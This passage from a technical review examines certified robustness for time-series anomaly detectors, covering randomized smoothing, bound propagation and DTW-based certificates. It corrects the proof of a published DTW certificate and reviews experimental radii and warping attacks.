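| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

In the tank example, direct calculation gave both windows a radius of 2. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 1,000 copies could certify a radius of at most 1.23 for either window. That maximum is also well below the ℓ2 distance of 4.4 that Tariq and colleagues' limit allows in a server window.

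Chiang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues print the sum with i running from 1 to k, which is off by one. As printed, the formula has no ceiling, because with k = n the sum is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ, which is almost 1 for any high percentile. This error may have affected the published results. Liu and colleagues report maximum DTW radii of up to 2.35 at σ = 0.5 with 1,000 copies. Their conversion from ℓ2 to DTW can only make a radius smaller, so the ℓ2 radius behind the 2.35 figure must be at least that large. An ℓ2 radius of 2.35 at this noise level would take about five million copies. If the code follows the printed formula, that would explain the discrepancy, and the largest radii would not be valid certificates at the stated confidence.

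The number of copies also determines how much computation certification takes. Liu and colleagues list 708,420 time steps in the test half of the server data, so certifying one window per time step with 1,000 copies takes about 708 million runs of the detector. In live use, 28 machines reporting once a minute would need 28,000 runs a minute. The copies don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle many at once, and a small detector could probably keep up. Large models are slower. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one photograph with 100,000 copies on 2019 hardware.

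A defender can avoid most of this computation by certifying only some windows. Cohen and colleagues used as few as 100 copies per photograph to get the smoothed decision without a radius, which took 0.15 seconds. With 100 copies, the procedure abstained on 12% of the photographs, compared with 4% for 1,000 copies and 1% for 10,000. The error probability α applies to each window separately, so the chance of at least one false certificate grows over a long stream.

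### What the noise does to the detector

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise in a window of 1,900 readings has an ℓ2 norm of about 21.8 (0.5 × √1,900), while the largest radius that 1,000 copies can certify is 1.23. Most detectors are trained on clean data that contains no windows this noisy.

A larger version of the tank detector shows how much added noise can shrink the certified radius. Suppose the score is the ℓ2 distance from a normal profile of 1,900 readings. A perfectly normal window scores 0, an anomalous one scores 5, and the threshold is halfway between them, so by direct calculation each has a radius of 2.5. With noise at σ = 0.5, the normal window's copies score about 21.8 and the anomalous window's about 22.4, each with a standard deviation of roughly 0.36. Every copy exceeds the old threshold, so it no longer separates the two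 windows. Even with a new threshold halfway between the two medians, only about 79% of the copies fall on the correct side, and the certified radius drops from 2.5 to about 0.4.

Defenders therefore train the detector on noisy data, as Cohen and colleagues did with their classifiers, or use a denoiser to remove most of the noise before the detector sees the window. The guarantee still holds with a denoiser because the theorem applies to the denoiser and detector together as a single function. Liu and colleagues include a denoiser, which lets them certify detectors that others have already trained. When Chiang and colleagues left out the denoiser, the vision system's average precision, a summary of precision and recall, fell by about 20 percentage points.

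Even with a denoiser, their smoothing lowered the system's average precision from 48.7% to 31.9%, and only 4.2% was guaranteed against changes of up to 0.36. Yet when they attacked the smoothed system within that limit, recall fell by only 1.1%. They conclude that the system is much more robust than the bound implies, though the attack may have been weak.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar gap for network intrusion detectors. In every test, the share of correct decisions that survived an attack was higher than the certified accuracy, in one case by about 30 percentage points. Part of the difference arises because certified accuracy also counts the detector's original mistakes and abstentions as failures. Another part comes from using only 200 copies, which at α = 0.001 would limit the radius to 1.83σ. But the attacks were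 designed using a stand-in model rather than the detector itself, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

### Certificates without random sampling

Bound propagation starts with the set of all windows that the attacker could produce and bounds the values that each layer of the network could produce in response. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. If the highest possible score is at or below γ, no attack within the budget can cause a false alarm, and if the lowest possible score is above γ, no such attack can hide the anomaly. The result is certain rather than highly probable, and it applies to the original detector.

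The intervals tend to grow too wide because they don't record how quantities depend on one another. Suppose two sensors each read between 49.9 and 50.1. One unit in the network computes how far the first sensor is above the second (or 0 if it is below), and another unit computes the reverse. Each can reach 0.2, so the interval for their sum runs from 0 to 0.4. But the two units can't both be positive at once, so the true maximum is 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. In a recurrent detector, which feeds its result from each time step into the next, they can also build up over time. If every step widened the interval by 10%, after 50 steps it would be about 117 times as wide.

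Linear relaxation reduces the problem by bounding each unit with straight-line functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. Complete methods split the calculation into cases until they reach an exact answer, which can take a very long time. All these methods depend on the type of network. According to Cullen and colleagues, they also require changes to training and need more time and memory as the model grows.

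*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches on Kitsune, a detector made of several small autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input). Like many time-series detectors, Kitsune scores its input, in this case network packets, by reconstruction error. The table gives the time to certify 1,000 packets and the mean radius for two datasets, each named after the attack it contains.

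| Method | Mirai: time | Mirai: mean radius | SSDP flood: time | SSDP flood: mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation (CROWN-IBP) | 194 s | 0.28 | 132 s | 0.51 |
| Complete method (α-CROWN) | 14,122 s | 0.30 | 10,251 s | 0.56 |
| Ordinary smoothing, 10,000 copies | 13 s | 0.20 | 14 s | 0.78 |
| BARS | 20 s | 0.42 | 20 s | 1.31 |

Smoothing was by far the fastest, at about 13 milliseconds per packet. Part of the difference comes from the test, because the other methods can check only one radius at a time and Wang and colleagues ran them at 100 radii. Neither smoothing nor the other methods consistently certified larger radii. Ordinary smoothing can certify larger radii than a complete method, as it did on the SSDP data, because it certifies the smoothed detector, which may be more stable than the original.

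BARS is a form of smoothing that adds more noise to some features than to others. This makes sense when the features measure different things, as the channels of a plant do. Its radius is an average over all the features, so it can be large even when one feature has little protection. The BARS figures in the table also rely on an approximate formula for Φ. With the exact formula, the mean radii were 0.16 and 0.48, smaller than those of ordinary smoothing.

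A Lipschitz certificate limits how fast the score can change with the input, as in the tank example. For an ordinary network, one can multiply the layers' limits, but the product quickly becomes too large to be useful. For example, five layers that could each double a change give a combined limit of 32, even if no real input ever makes all five do so at once.

The one-class detector of Béthune and colleagues avoids this, because none of its layers can increase the distance between two inputs. It learns from normal data only, and they train it to estimate the signed distance from a point to the edge of those data. This training also requires examples that are not normal, so they generate artificial points just outside the current boundary. A single run of the trained detector produces both a score and a certificate. They could also compute a guaranteed value of the AUROC (the chance that a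 randomly chosen anomaly looks more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal point) with no more computation than the ordinary value requires. They tested the method on tables and images, not on time series, and found only one earlier certified method for this kind of detector, based on interval bounds.

Cullen and colleagues write that, in general, Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing but fit fewer types of network and often certify smaller radii. They could still suit a plant with a small detector and no computing power to spare. An operator who has bought a large pre-trained detector has little choice but to use smoothing.

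### Certified time-series classifiers

Time-series classifiers, which assign a whole series to a known class, are the models most similar to a certified anomaly detector. In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary smoothing performed only modestly on time series, especially on datasets where the classifier was already fragile.

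A common remedy is to train several networks and average their outputs, which makes the votes more consistent and so increases the radius. Dong and colleagues get a similar effect from one network. During training, they add noise to each series and blank out randomly chosen time steps. To certify a series, they apply a small set of fixed masks to each noisy copy, average the network's outputs over the masks, and count the result as one vote. The masks must be the same for every input because the proof requires the classifier to give identical inputs the same output.

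If the outputs under different masks have a correlation of ζ, averaging over m masks reduces their variance to

(1 + ζ(m − 1)) / m

of what it was. With five masks and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 60%, and no number of masks could bring it below 50%. In tests on a standard collection of time-series datasets, the method clearly beat a single network for convolutional and attention-based models, and matched or exceeded separately trained networks. It saves training time but not running time, since n noisy copies and m masks still take n × m runs. Its radii are probably smaller than they need to be. Dong and colleagues use an older formula, which Cohen and colleagues had shown to give smaller radii than theirs from the same votes.

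Other researchers have replaced Gaussian noise with changes that suit the data. *Guaranteeing Robustness Against Real-World Perturbations In Time Series Classification* (Franco, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2024) extends smoothing to arbitrary transformations and tests it on a classifier for the car industry. For network traffic, *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues) certifies against attackers who delay packets, pad them or insert dummy ones.

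Classifiers are trained on labelled examples of every class, so their developers can add noise to these examples and train the classifier to distinguish the classes despite it. Most anomaly detectors lack such labels. A detector trained only on normal data, such as ARTA, is not trained on noisy anomalies, so certificates against false alarms may be easier to obtain than certificates against evasion.

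## Can a certificate cover shifts and stretches in time?

The certificates described so far measure an attacker's change in ℓ2 distance, which compares only readings at the same time step. An attacker can also change when readings arrive while barely changing their values, for example by delaying them a few seconds. Liu and colleagues designed a certificate for such distortions, apparently the only one for anomaly detectors. It covers small shifts and stretches, but only in windows whose readings vary little, and an error in the last step of the proof makes the certified radii too large.

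### Why ℓ2 distance misjudges a delay

A window of 50 readings might alternate between 0 and 1, such as the state of a valve that opens and closes at every step. If the readings arrive one step late, every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 becomes a 0. Each reading changes by 1, so the ℓ2 distance between the original and delayed windows is √50, or about 7.1. An attacker who replaces every reading with 0.5 erases the signal but changes each reading by only 0.5, so the ℓ2 distance is about 3.5, half that of the one-step delay.

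A delay produces a smaller ℓ2 distance when the signal changes slowly. If a level rises once from 0 to 1 and stays there, a one-step delay changes one reading and gives a distance of 1, while a four-step delay changes four readings and gives a distance of 2. The distance therefore depends on how much the signal moves as well as on how long the delay is.

This problem also occurs in real data. In WISDM, a collection of movement recordings, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022, *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*) found recordings of different activities within an ℓ2 distance of 2 of each other. Two standard attacks needed a budget of at least 2 to fool a classifier on more than 70% of the recordings. An attack with that budget could make a recording of one activity really look like another, in which case the classifier would be right to change its answer.

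### Measuring distance after alignment

Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns two series as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. One reading may match several neighbouring readings in the other series, but the alignment must start with both first readings, end with both last readings and never go back in time. In *Exact indexing of dynamic time warping*, Keogh and Ratanamahatana (2004) call ℓ2 distance "very brittle" and recommend DTW instead because it can match similar shapes that are out of phase.

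To find the best alignment of two windows x and z with T readings each, one fills in a grid. The cell C(i, j) holds the lowest cost of aligning the first i readings of x with the first j readings of z:

C(i, j) = (xᵢ − zⱼ)² + min{C(i − 1, j), C(i, j − 1), C(i − 1, j − 1)}.

The DTW distance is the square root of the last cell, √C(T, T). With several channels, one sums the squared differences across channels for each pair of time steps. A warping band limits the alignment to pairs of readings at most w steps apart, so one fills in only the cells where |i − j| ≤ w. Liu and colleagues use w = 4 for their windows of 50 steps.

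Suppose that a tank's level reads x = (50, 50, 53, 50, 50), and that an attacker delays the peak by one step and lowers it slightly, to z = (50, 50, 50, 52, 50). With a band of w = 1 the grid looks like this, with the readings of x down the side and those of z along the top:

| | 50 | 50 | 50 | 52 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| **50** | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| **53** | – | 9 | 9 | 1 | – |
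| **50** | – | – | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| **50** | – | – | – | 9 | 1 |

The alignment with the smallest total squared difference matches the 53 with the 52, which contributes (53 − 52)² = 1, and matches every other reading with an equal one. The DTW distance is therefore 1, which is the drop in the peak, and the delay adds nothing to it. The ℓ2 distance is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6.

For the alternating window, DTW distance ranks the two changes more sensibly. A delay still gives a distance above zero, because DTW has to pair the first readings of the two windows with each other, and likewise the last readings.

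| Change to the alternating window | ℓ2 distance | DTW distance |
|---|---|---|
| Delay by one step | 7.07 | 1.41 |
| Replace every reading with 0.5 | 3.54 | 3.54 |

The DTW distance is never larger than the ℓ2 distance, because matching each reading with the one at the same time step is one of the allowed alignments. Belkhouja and colleagues use this to prove that a DTW budget allows every change that an ℓ2 budget of the same size allows, and others too.

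DTW also violates the triangle inequality, which the tank detector's certificate relied on. For example, a short pulse (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) is at a DTW distance of 1 from a flat window (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). It is at distance 0 from a longer pulse (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), because DTW can stretch the short pulse to match the longer one. Under the triangle inequality, the longer pulse would then be at most 1 from the flat window, but its distance is √3, or about 1.73.

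The band is an assumption about the attacker. For servers that report once a minute, w = 4 means shifts of up to four minutes can add nothing to the measured distance, while longer ones add about as much as changes in value. Belkhouja and colleagues set a similar limit because, when they allowed alignments that matched a few readings with very many, the altered series no longer resembled the originals.

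### Attacks that exploit the alignment

Belkhouja and colleagues built an attack around DTW distance that aims to make a classifier output a wrong class the attacker chooses. They tested it on classifiers, not on anomaly detectors.

Attackers usually refine a change over thousands of small steps, and using DTW would mean finding the best alignment again at each step. Belkhouja and colleagues avoid this by picking one alignment at random and keeping it. The distance along any alignment is at least the distance along the best one, so a series that is close to the original along the chosen alignment is also close in DTW distance. Fixing the alignment also makes the number of comparisons per step grow with T instead of T². By repeating the attack with other random alignments, they get many different altered series from one original.

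Besides a term for fooling the classifier, the attack makes the following quantity as small as possible:

α₁ × (cost along the chosen alignment) − α₂ × (cost along the diagonal).

The diagonal matches equal time steps, so the distance along it measures the ordinary ℓ2 change. The minus sign steers the attack towards changes that are small in DTW distance but large in ℓ2 distance, which are missing from the training of a defence built on small ℓ2 changes.

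The attack succeeded on every series when the attacker knew the classifier. Belkhouja and colleagues also tested it on networks the attacker did not know, including networks trained to resist PGD and FGS, two standard attacks that limit the change to the readings without aligning the series. The table gives the success rate for recurrent and transformer networks on four public datasets.

| Dataset | Recurrent, ordinary training | Recurrent, trained against PGD | Transformer, ordinary training | Transformer, trained against PGD |
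|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy | 89% | 75% | 85% | 65% |
| ERing | 98% | 91% | 73% | 69% |
| Heartbeat | 65% | 55% | 91% | 85% |
| RacketSports | 91% | 85% | 73% | 66% |

Training against PGD lowered the attack's success rate by between 4 and 20 percentage points, and training against FGS gave almost the same figures. Both used only small changes, so training on larger ones might have worked better. The attack tries to keep the DTW distance low but has no fixed limit on it, so the success rates don't correspond to a particular DTW budget. Many of these attacks still succeed against a defence trained on ℓ2-style changes, but we can't tell from these rates how wide a range of changes a certificate would have to cover to rule them out.

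Random time distortions are a poor substitute for deliberate attacks, both in training a network and in testing it. Belkhouja and colleagues trained a network on series stretched and squeezed at random. On the Epilepsy data, it classified 90% of new randomly warped series correctly but only 26% of attacked ones. Training on examples from the attack itself raised accuracy on attacked series to 96%. On the Heartbeat data, accuracy on attacked series was 20% after training on random warping and 96% after training on the attack. A plant's detector may therefore cope well with ordinary clock errors and network delays but still fail against deliberate ones.

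None of this contradicts an ℓ2 certificate. If a detector has a certified ℓ2 radius of 1, the guarantee doesn't cover a delay at an ℓ2 distance of 7, however small its DTW distance.

### From an ℓ2 radius to a DTW radius

Randomized smoothing has no obvious counterpart for dynamic time warping (DTW) distance, because its proof depends on the ℓ2 size of the attacker's change. Liu and colleagues therefore use percentile smoothing to compute an ordinary ℓ2 radius r around the input window x. They then look for a DTW radius e small enough that every window within e of x in DTW distance is also within r of x in ℓ2 distance, so the ℓ2 certificate already covers it.

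To find e, they need to know how small the DTW distance can get for a window outside the ℓ2 ball. Calculating this exactly is hard, so they replace DTW with a simpler quantity, LB, that never exceeds it, and set

e = inf{LB(x, x′) : ‖x − x′‖ > r},

where inf stands for the greatest lower bound, in effect the smallest value. Every window x′ outside the ball then has LB(x, x′) ≥ e, and its DTW distance is at least as large. A window with a DTW distance below e must therefore lie inside the ball, where the decision cannot flip. This inclusion is the core of the method, and it is sound.

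For LB they use the Keogh bound, which Keogh and Ratanamahatana developed to search large collections of time series without calculating DTW for each one. It starts by drawing an envelope around x. At each time step i, the upper edge Uᵢ is the highest reading of x within w steps, and the lower edge Lᵢ is the lowest. The bound looks only at how far x′ strays outside the envelope:

LB(x, x′) = √(Σ gᵢ²),

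where gᵢ is the distance from x′ᵢ to the interval [Lᵢ, Uᵢ], or 0 if x′ᵢ lies inside it.

Any allowed alignment must match x′ᵢ with at least one reading of x within w steps. That reading lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, so the match adds at least gᵢ². Summing over all time steps gives LB ≤ DTW. The argument requires the band, which *Exact Indexing of Time Series under Dynamic Time Warping* (2020) states as a condition in its version of the theorem. Rath and Manmatha extended the bound to several channels in *Lower-Bounding of Dynamic Time Warping Distances for Multivariate Time Series*.

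In the example with the delayed peak, the envelope of x = (50, 50, 53, 50, 50) runs from 50 to 53 at the three middle steps and is exactly 50 at the ends. All of z lies inside this envelope, so the Keogh bound is 0, although the DTW distance is 1.

Liu and colleagues next measure how much room the envelope leaves. The slack at step i is the distance from xᵢ to the further edge,

Δᵢ = max(Uᵢ − xᵢ, xᵢ − Lᵢ),

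and two numbers sum up the slack of the whole window:

R = √(Σ Δᵢ²) and M = max Δᵢ.

An attacker can move every reading by its slack and travel an ℓ2 distance of up to R while the Keogh bound stays at or near 0. If r ≤ R, the method cannot rule out that a free change leaves the ℓ2 ball, and e is 0. If r > R, any window outside the ball must leave the envelope somewhere, and the published radius is

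e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M.

### The error in the last step

The formula for e assumes an attacker who uses up the slack at every time step and then puts all the excess beyond the envelope on the step with the most slack. Checking the proof shows that the attacker can leave the ball with less excess by spreading it over the steps in proportion to their slack, so the formula's attack is not the minimum that Liu and colleagues take it to be.

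An example with two time steps shows this. Suppose the slacks are 3 and 4, so R = 5 and M = 4, and let r = 10. The published attacker moves the first reading by 3 and the second by about 9.54, which gives an ℓ2 distance of 10. The second reading ends up about 5.54 beyond the envelope, so e ≈ 5.54. Another attacker moves the readings by 6 and 8, which is also a distance of 10. They end up 3 and 4 beyond the envelope, so the Keogh bound is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is less than e.

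The general result takes a few lines. Split any change into the part that uses up slack and the part that goes beyond the envelope. The first part has a length of at most R. The second is no longer than the Keogh bound. By the triangle inequality, which does hold for ℓ2 distance,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ R + LB(x, x′).

So a window more than r away has a Keogh bound of more than r − R. The two parts add up fully only if they point in the same direction, which is what spreading the excess in proportion to the slack achieves. (The same result follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) The corrected radius is therefore

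e = r − R for r > R, and 0 otherwise.

It is smaller than the published one whenever M < R, that is, whenever more than one time step has any slack. *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (2008) had already bounded the error of the Keogh bound by the distance from a series to its envelope, called R here.

The theorem is false as well as its proof being flawed, although the Keogh bound is cautious enough that the theorem could have held anyway. One counterexample uses 50 readings that alternate between 0 and 0.1, with r = 0.777. The envelope runs from 0 to 0.1 throughout, so every slack is 0.1, M is 0.1 and R is 0.1 × √50, or about 0.707. The published formula gives e ≈ 0.237.

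Now let x′ be 0.11 wherever x is 0, and −0.01 wherever x is 0.1. Each reading has moved by 0.11, so the ℓ2 distance is 0.11 × √50 ≈ 0.778, just outside the certified ball. But x′ looks almost exactly like x delayed by one step. If each reading is matched with its neighbour, the first and last pairs cost 0.11² each and the other 49 pairs cost 0.01² each:

√(2 × 0.0121 + 49 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.171.

The decision can change between x and x′ even though their DTW distance is at most 0.171, well within the published radius of 0.237. Suppose the detector's score measures how far a window has moved from x in the direction of x′, with an alarm threshold of 0.777. Adding Gaussian noise and taking the median leaves this score unchanged, and with exact percentiles its certified ℓ2 radius at x is exactly 0.777. The score is 0 at x, which raises no alarm, and 0.778 at x′, which does. Reversing the score gives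 an example in which the same change hides an anomaly.

The corrected radius for this window is 0.777 − 0.707, or about 0.070. The largest safe radius is between 0.070 and 0.171.

How much the published formula overstates a radius depends on how far r exceeds R. These are the figures for the same window, with different ℓ2 radii:

| ℓ2 radius r | Published DTW radius | Corrected DTW radius | Published ÷ corrected |
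|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 0.169 | 0.043 | 3.9 |
| 0.777 | 0.237 | 0.070 | 3.4 |
| 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.293 | 2.1 |
| 1.230 | 0.911 | 0.523 | 1.7 |

Windows that only just qualify are the worst affected. Their ratio approaches R/M, which can be as high as √50, or about 7, for one channel of 50 steps. In a window where a single step accounts for nearly all the slack, the two formulas give almost the same result.

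Liu and colleagues also sketch an extension to distances other than ℓ2, but its formula has a more serious problem. It replaces R with the radius of the largest ball around x that fits inside the envelope. That radius is always 0, because a window touches the upper edge of its envelope at its highest reading. For ℓ2 distance, the formula would therefore give e = r for every window, which contradicts the main theorem and would make the alternating window safe up to 0.777. The triangle inequality again gives a sound replacement, r − R, with both quantities measured in the distance concerned. *Exact Indexing for Massive Time Series Databases under Time Warping Distance* (2009) gives the Keogh bound in the general form this requires.

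Liu and colleagues presented the certificate at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and the version they posted in May 2026 contains the same step. The conference page carries no erratum, and there appears to be no published discussion of the proof. Correcting the results would be easy. Given the R and M of a window, a published radius e turns into

√(R² + 2Me + e²) − R,

so nobody would have to run the detectors again. Without those two numbers for each window, readers cannot tell how far the published averages would fall.

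### Which windows can have a certificate

Both formulas require r > R, so the correction makes certificates smaller but doesn't change which windows receive one. It reduces the allowance for changes in value on top of the distortion in time. The protection against pure timing changes stays the same. A window that is only a shifted or stretched copy of x within the band, with a DTW distance of 0, lies inside the envelope and is therefore within R of x. If r > R, it cannot flip the decision.

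However, the conversion adds no robustness, because every window that the DTW certificate covers was already inside the ℓ2 ball. It only shows the defender that the ball is big enough to contain certain delays.

Whether the ball is big enough depends on how much the readings vary. In a flat window the slack is 0, so e equals r. As the readings vary more, R quickly exceeds any radius that smoothing can provide. Suppose a flat window has one spike of height h, well away from its ends, and w = 4. The envelope is h high for nine steps, each with a slack of h, so R = 3h. With noise of σ = 0.5 and 1,000 copies, smoothing cannot certify an ℓ2 radius above 1.23. A spike of 0.42 gives R = 1.26, so no certificate is possible, however clear-cut the detector's decision.

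An attacker could exploit this. Changing one reading in a flat window by 0.42, an ℓ2 change of the same size, is enough to make the defender abstain.

Anomalies often show up as sudden movement, so this limit will tend to favour normal windows. The tank detector has an ℓ2 radius of 2 for both of its example windows, calculated directly from its score. With a band of one step, the two windows fare quite differently:

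| | Normal window (50, 50, 51, 50) | Anomalous window (50, 53, 54, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius r | 2 | 2 |
| Slacks Δᵢ | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 4, 4 |
| R | 1.73 | 7.07 |
| Published DTW radius | 0.41 | 0 |
| Corrected DTW radius | 0.27 | 0 |

The normal window keeps a small guarantee against false alarms, but the anomalous window has none against evasion. An attacker can hide the anomaly more easily by moving readings in time. Sending (50, 50, 53, 50) delays the 53 by one step and drops the 54, which gives a score of exactly 3, so no alarm sounds. This is an ℓ2 change of about 3.2 but a DTW change of only 1, half the budget that an ℓ2 attacker needs. Some anomalies are less exposed, such as a stuck sensor, which produces a flat window. Flat windows are the easiest kind to certify, if the detector flags them at all.

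Extra channels make the condition harder to meet because their slacks add up in R while the ceiling on r stays the same. For one channel of 50 steps, an ℓ2 radius of 1.23 allows a root-mean-square slack of up to 1.23/√50, or about 0.17. For a server window with 38 channels, it allows 1.23/√1,900, or about 0.03. At σ = 0.5, the noise is more than 15 times as large as the movement the certificate covers. Channels that barely move add almost nothing to R, so a window with many idle metrics can still qualify. Liu and colleagues attribute weak certificates on two of their datasets, satellite telemetry and SWAN, to large numbers of channels and greater variance.

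A wider band has a similar effect, since each reading then has more neighbours that can widen the envelope. With one detector on the server data, the share of certified windows fell from 83% at w = 2 to 71% at w = 10, so a defender who wants protection against longer delays will have fewer protected windows. In longer windows, slack adds up over more steps. At w = 4, the share was 93% for windows of 10 steps and 41% for windows of 200, although the noise also disturbs a detector more in a longer window.

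### Tighter bounds and other approaches

Liu and colleagues suggest that a more precise lower bound could strengthen the guarantee. Researchers have developed several for searching large databases. *Faster Sequential Search with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (2008) adds a second pass to the Keogh bound. The first pass measures how far x′ falls outside the envelope of x. The second moves x′ to the nearest points inside that envelope, draws an envelope around the result and measures how far x falls outside it. For the delayed peak, the Keogh bound was 0. In the second pass, the 53 in x lies 1 above an envelope that reaches 52, which raises the bound to 1, exactly the DTW distance.

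*Elastic bands across the path* (2018) instead changes how the bound treats the two ends of a series, where an alignment has fewer possible matches. That could help with rapid oscillations like the alternating window, where most of the distance caused by the delay comes from the first and last readings.

Using either bound in a certificate would take more than swapping in a new formula, because a certificate needs the bound's smallest value over every window outside the ball, whereas a search only has to evaluate the bound for a given pair of series. Nobody seems to have worked out this minimum for either bound.

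Even an exact calculation of DTW would barely reduce the ℓ2 radius r that the certificate needs. An attacker can widen the single spike of height h from one step to nine without adding any DTW distance, since all nine readings match the original one. The widened spike is at an ℓ2 distance of √8 × h, or about 2.8h, from the original. Any ℓ2 ball used for the certificate must contain it, so r must exceed 2.8h. The Keogh bound requires 3h, which is only slightly more.

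Overcoming this limit would require a proof that doesn't rely on ℓ2 distance. One option might be to shift the copies randomly in time instead of adding noise to their values. Belkhouja and Doppa's *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* limits how far an attacker may change statistical features of a series and certifies bounds on that change. However, its guarantee is for classifiers, and bounding the change in these features does not bound how far the series can be delayed.

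Other researchers have made models more tolerant of warping without proving anything about attacks. In *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) train classifiers against the worst changes they can find within a distance that allows for alignment. They report that the resulting models are more robust than those produced by earlier kinds of adversarial training. For anomaly detection, S and Bhadra (2025), in *Warping Resilient Robust Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series*, add a module that removes distortions in time before the data reach the detector. On five datasets, their method's F1-score was up to 7% better than that of the best of eight other methods. Such a module suits plants with drifting clocks or slow networks, but it may also remove the evidence of a fault in which something happens too late.

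## How much protection have experiments shown against each attack?

Liu and colleagues appear to have published the only measurements of a DTW certificate for anomaly detectors. They certified many windows against small changes, but most of the windows in their data are normal, so the results are better evidence of protection against false alarms than against hidden anomalies. They also attacked the certified detectors, but with changes larger than the certificates cover.

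### How large the certified radii are

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on each of eight test sets. Two sets contain NASA telemetry, from a soil-moisture satellite (SMAP) and a Mars rover (MSL). The others are the server data, solar observations (SWAN), credit-card transactions, drinking-water measurements and two single-channel series, UCR-1 and UCR-2. Of the detectors, TimesNet reconstructs each window, while COUTA and DeepSVDDTS measure how far it lies from a learned centre. By default, windows had 50 time steps, the warping band was 4, the noise level was σ = 0.5, and each window had 1,000 noisy copies. The table shows 10 of the 24 combinations of detector and test set.

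| Data | Detector | F1 before smoothing | F1 after smoothing | Mean DTW radius | Windows with a radius above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP | COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 0.037 | 51.06% |
| MSL | COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 0.057 | 55.92% |
| Servers | COUTA | 0.675 | 0.624 | 0.083 | 77.99% |
| Servers | DeepSVDDTS | 0.725 | 0.733 | 0.255 | 93.94% |
| SWAN | TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.013 | 10.56% |
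| Water | TimesNet | 0.778 | 0.550 | 0.120 | 99.07% |
| Water | DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.189 | 99.46% |
| UCR-1 | COUTA | 0.672 | 0.949 | 0.177 | 69.43% |
| UCR-1 | TimesNet | 0.886 | 0.845 | 0.011 | 25.30% |
| UCR-1 | DeepSVDDTS | 0.813 | 0.984 | 0.351 | 74.89% |

Across all 24 combinations, the mean radius ranged from 0.011 to 0.351, and the share of windows with any certificate ranged from 10.56% to 99.86%. These radii are small. On the server data, COUTA's mean radius was 0.083, one sixth of the standard deviation of the noise added to each reading. An ℓ2 change of 0.083, spread evenly over the 1,900 readings in a server window, changes each reading by about 0.002. The true radii are even smaller, because the published formula overstates them.

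Liu and colleagues say that smoothing reduces detection performance only minimally. It raised F1 in 13 combinations of detector and dataset and lowered it in 11, but some changes were large. TimesNet's F1 fell by 0.228 on the water data, and COUTA's rose by 0.277 on UCR-1.

Six of the published maximum radii exceed the sampling ceiling of 2.46σ, which is 1.23 at σ = 0.5 and 0.25 at σ = 0.1. DeepSVDDTS has maxima of 2.24 to 2.35 on three datasets at σ = 0.5, and COUTA has 0.32, 0.43 and 0.47 on three datasets at σ = 0.1. The problem may go beyond a few extreme windows, because COUTA's mean radius on the water data was larger at σ = 0.1 (0.192) than at σ = 0.5 (0.070), and less noise should normally give smaller radii.

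Elsewhere, more noise did produce larger radii, up to a point without much harm to detection. These are COUTA's results on two of the datasets:

| σ | Servers: F1 | Servers: mean radius | Servers: certified | UCR-1: F1 | UCR-1: mean radius | UCR-1: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.504 | 0.025 | 52% | 0.871 | 0.023 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.624 | 0.083 | 78% | 0.949 | 0.177 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 0.673 | 0.121 | 83% | 0.919 | 0.309 | 75% |
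| 2.0 | 0.315 | 0.456 | 95% | 0.821 | 0.541 | 83% |

On the server data, going from σ = 1.0 to σ = 2.0 nearly quadrupled the mean radius and more than halved F1.

Longer windows give a detector more context, and without smoothing, COUTA's F1 on the server data rose from 0.571 with 10-step windows to 0.681 with 200-step windows. With smoothing, it fell from 0.671 to 0.440. The mean radius was largest (0.119) with 100-step windows, where the smoothed detector's F1 was 0.447. Widening the band from 2 to 10 steps reduced the mean radius for 50-step windows from 0.090 to 0.074. It didn't affect F1, because the band is used only to calculate the certificate, not to detect anomalies.

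### Certified decisions can be wrong

The highest certified share in the study belongs to a detector that barely works. On the credit-card data, the three smoothed detectors rank in opposite orders for detection and certification:

| Detector | F1 | AUROC | Mean radius | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 0.450 | 0.846 | 0.028 | 51.75% |
| DeepSVDDTS | 0.119 | 0.719 | 0.105 | 91.55% |
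| COUTA | 0.003 | 0.300 | 0.232 | 99.86% |

*A Comparative Study on Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Time Series* (2022) reports 492 frauds among the 284,807 transactions in this dataset. A rule that flagged every transaction would have an F1 of about 0.003, the same as COUTA's, so COUTA may be flagging every transaction, or it may be missing nearly every fraud. Its AUROC fell from 0.900 before smoothing to 0.300 after, which means that it now usually scores a fraud as less anomalous than a normal transaction. The noise apparently ruined the detector but left its decisions very consistent, which is all the certificate requires.

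(Liu and colleagues list 284,807 time steps for training and the same number for testing, which is the whole dataset each time. Either they tested the detectors on their own training data or one of the two numbers is a mistake.)

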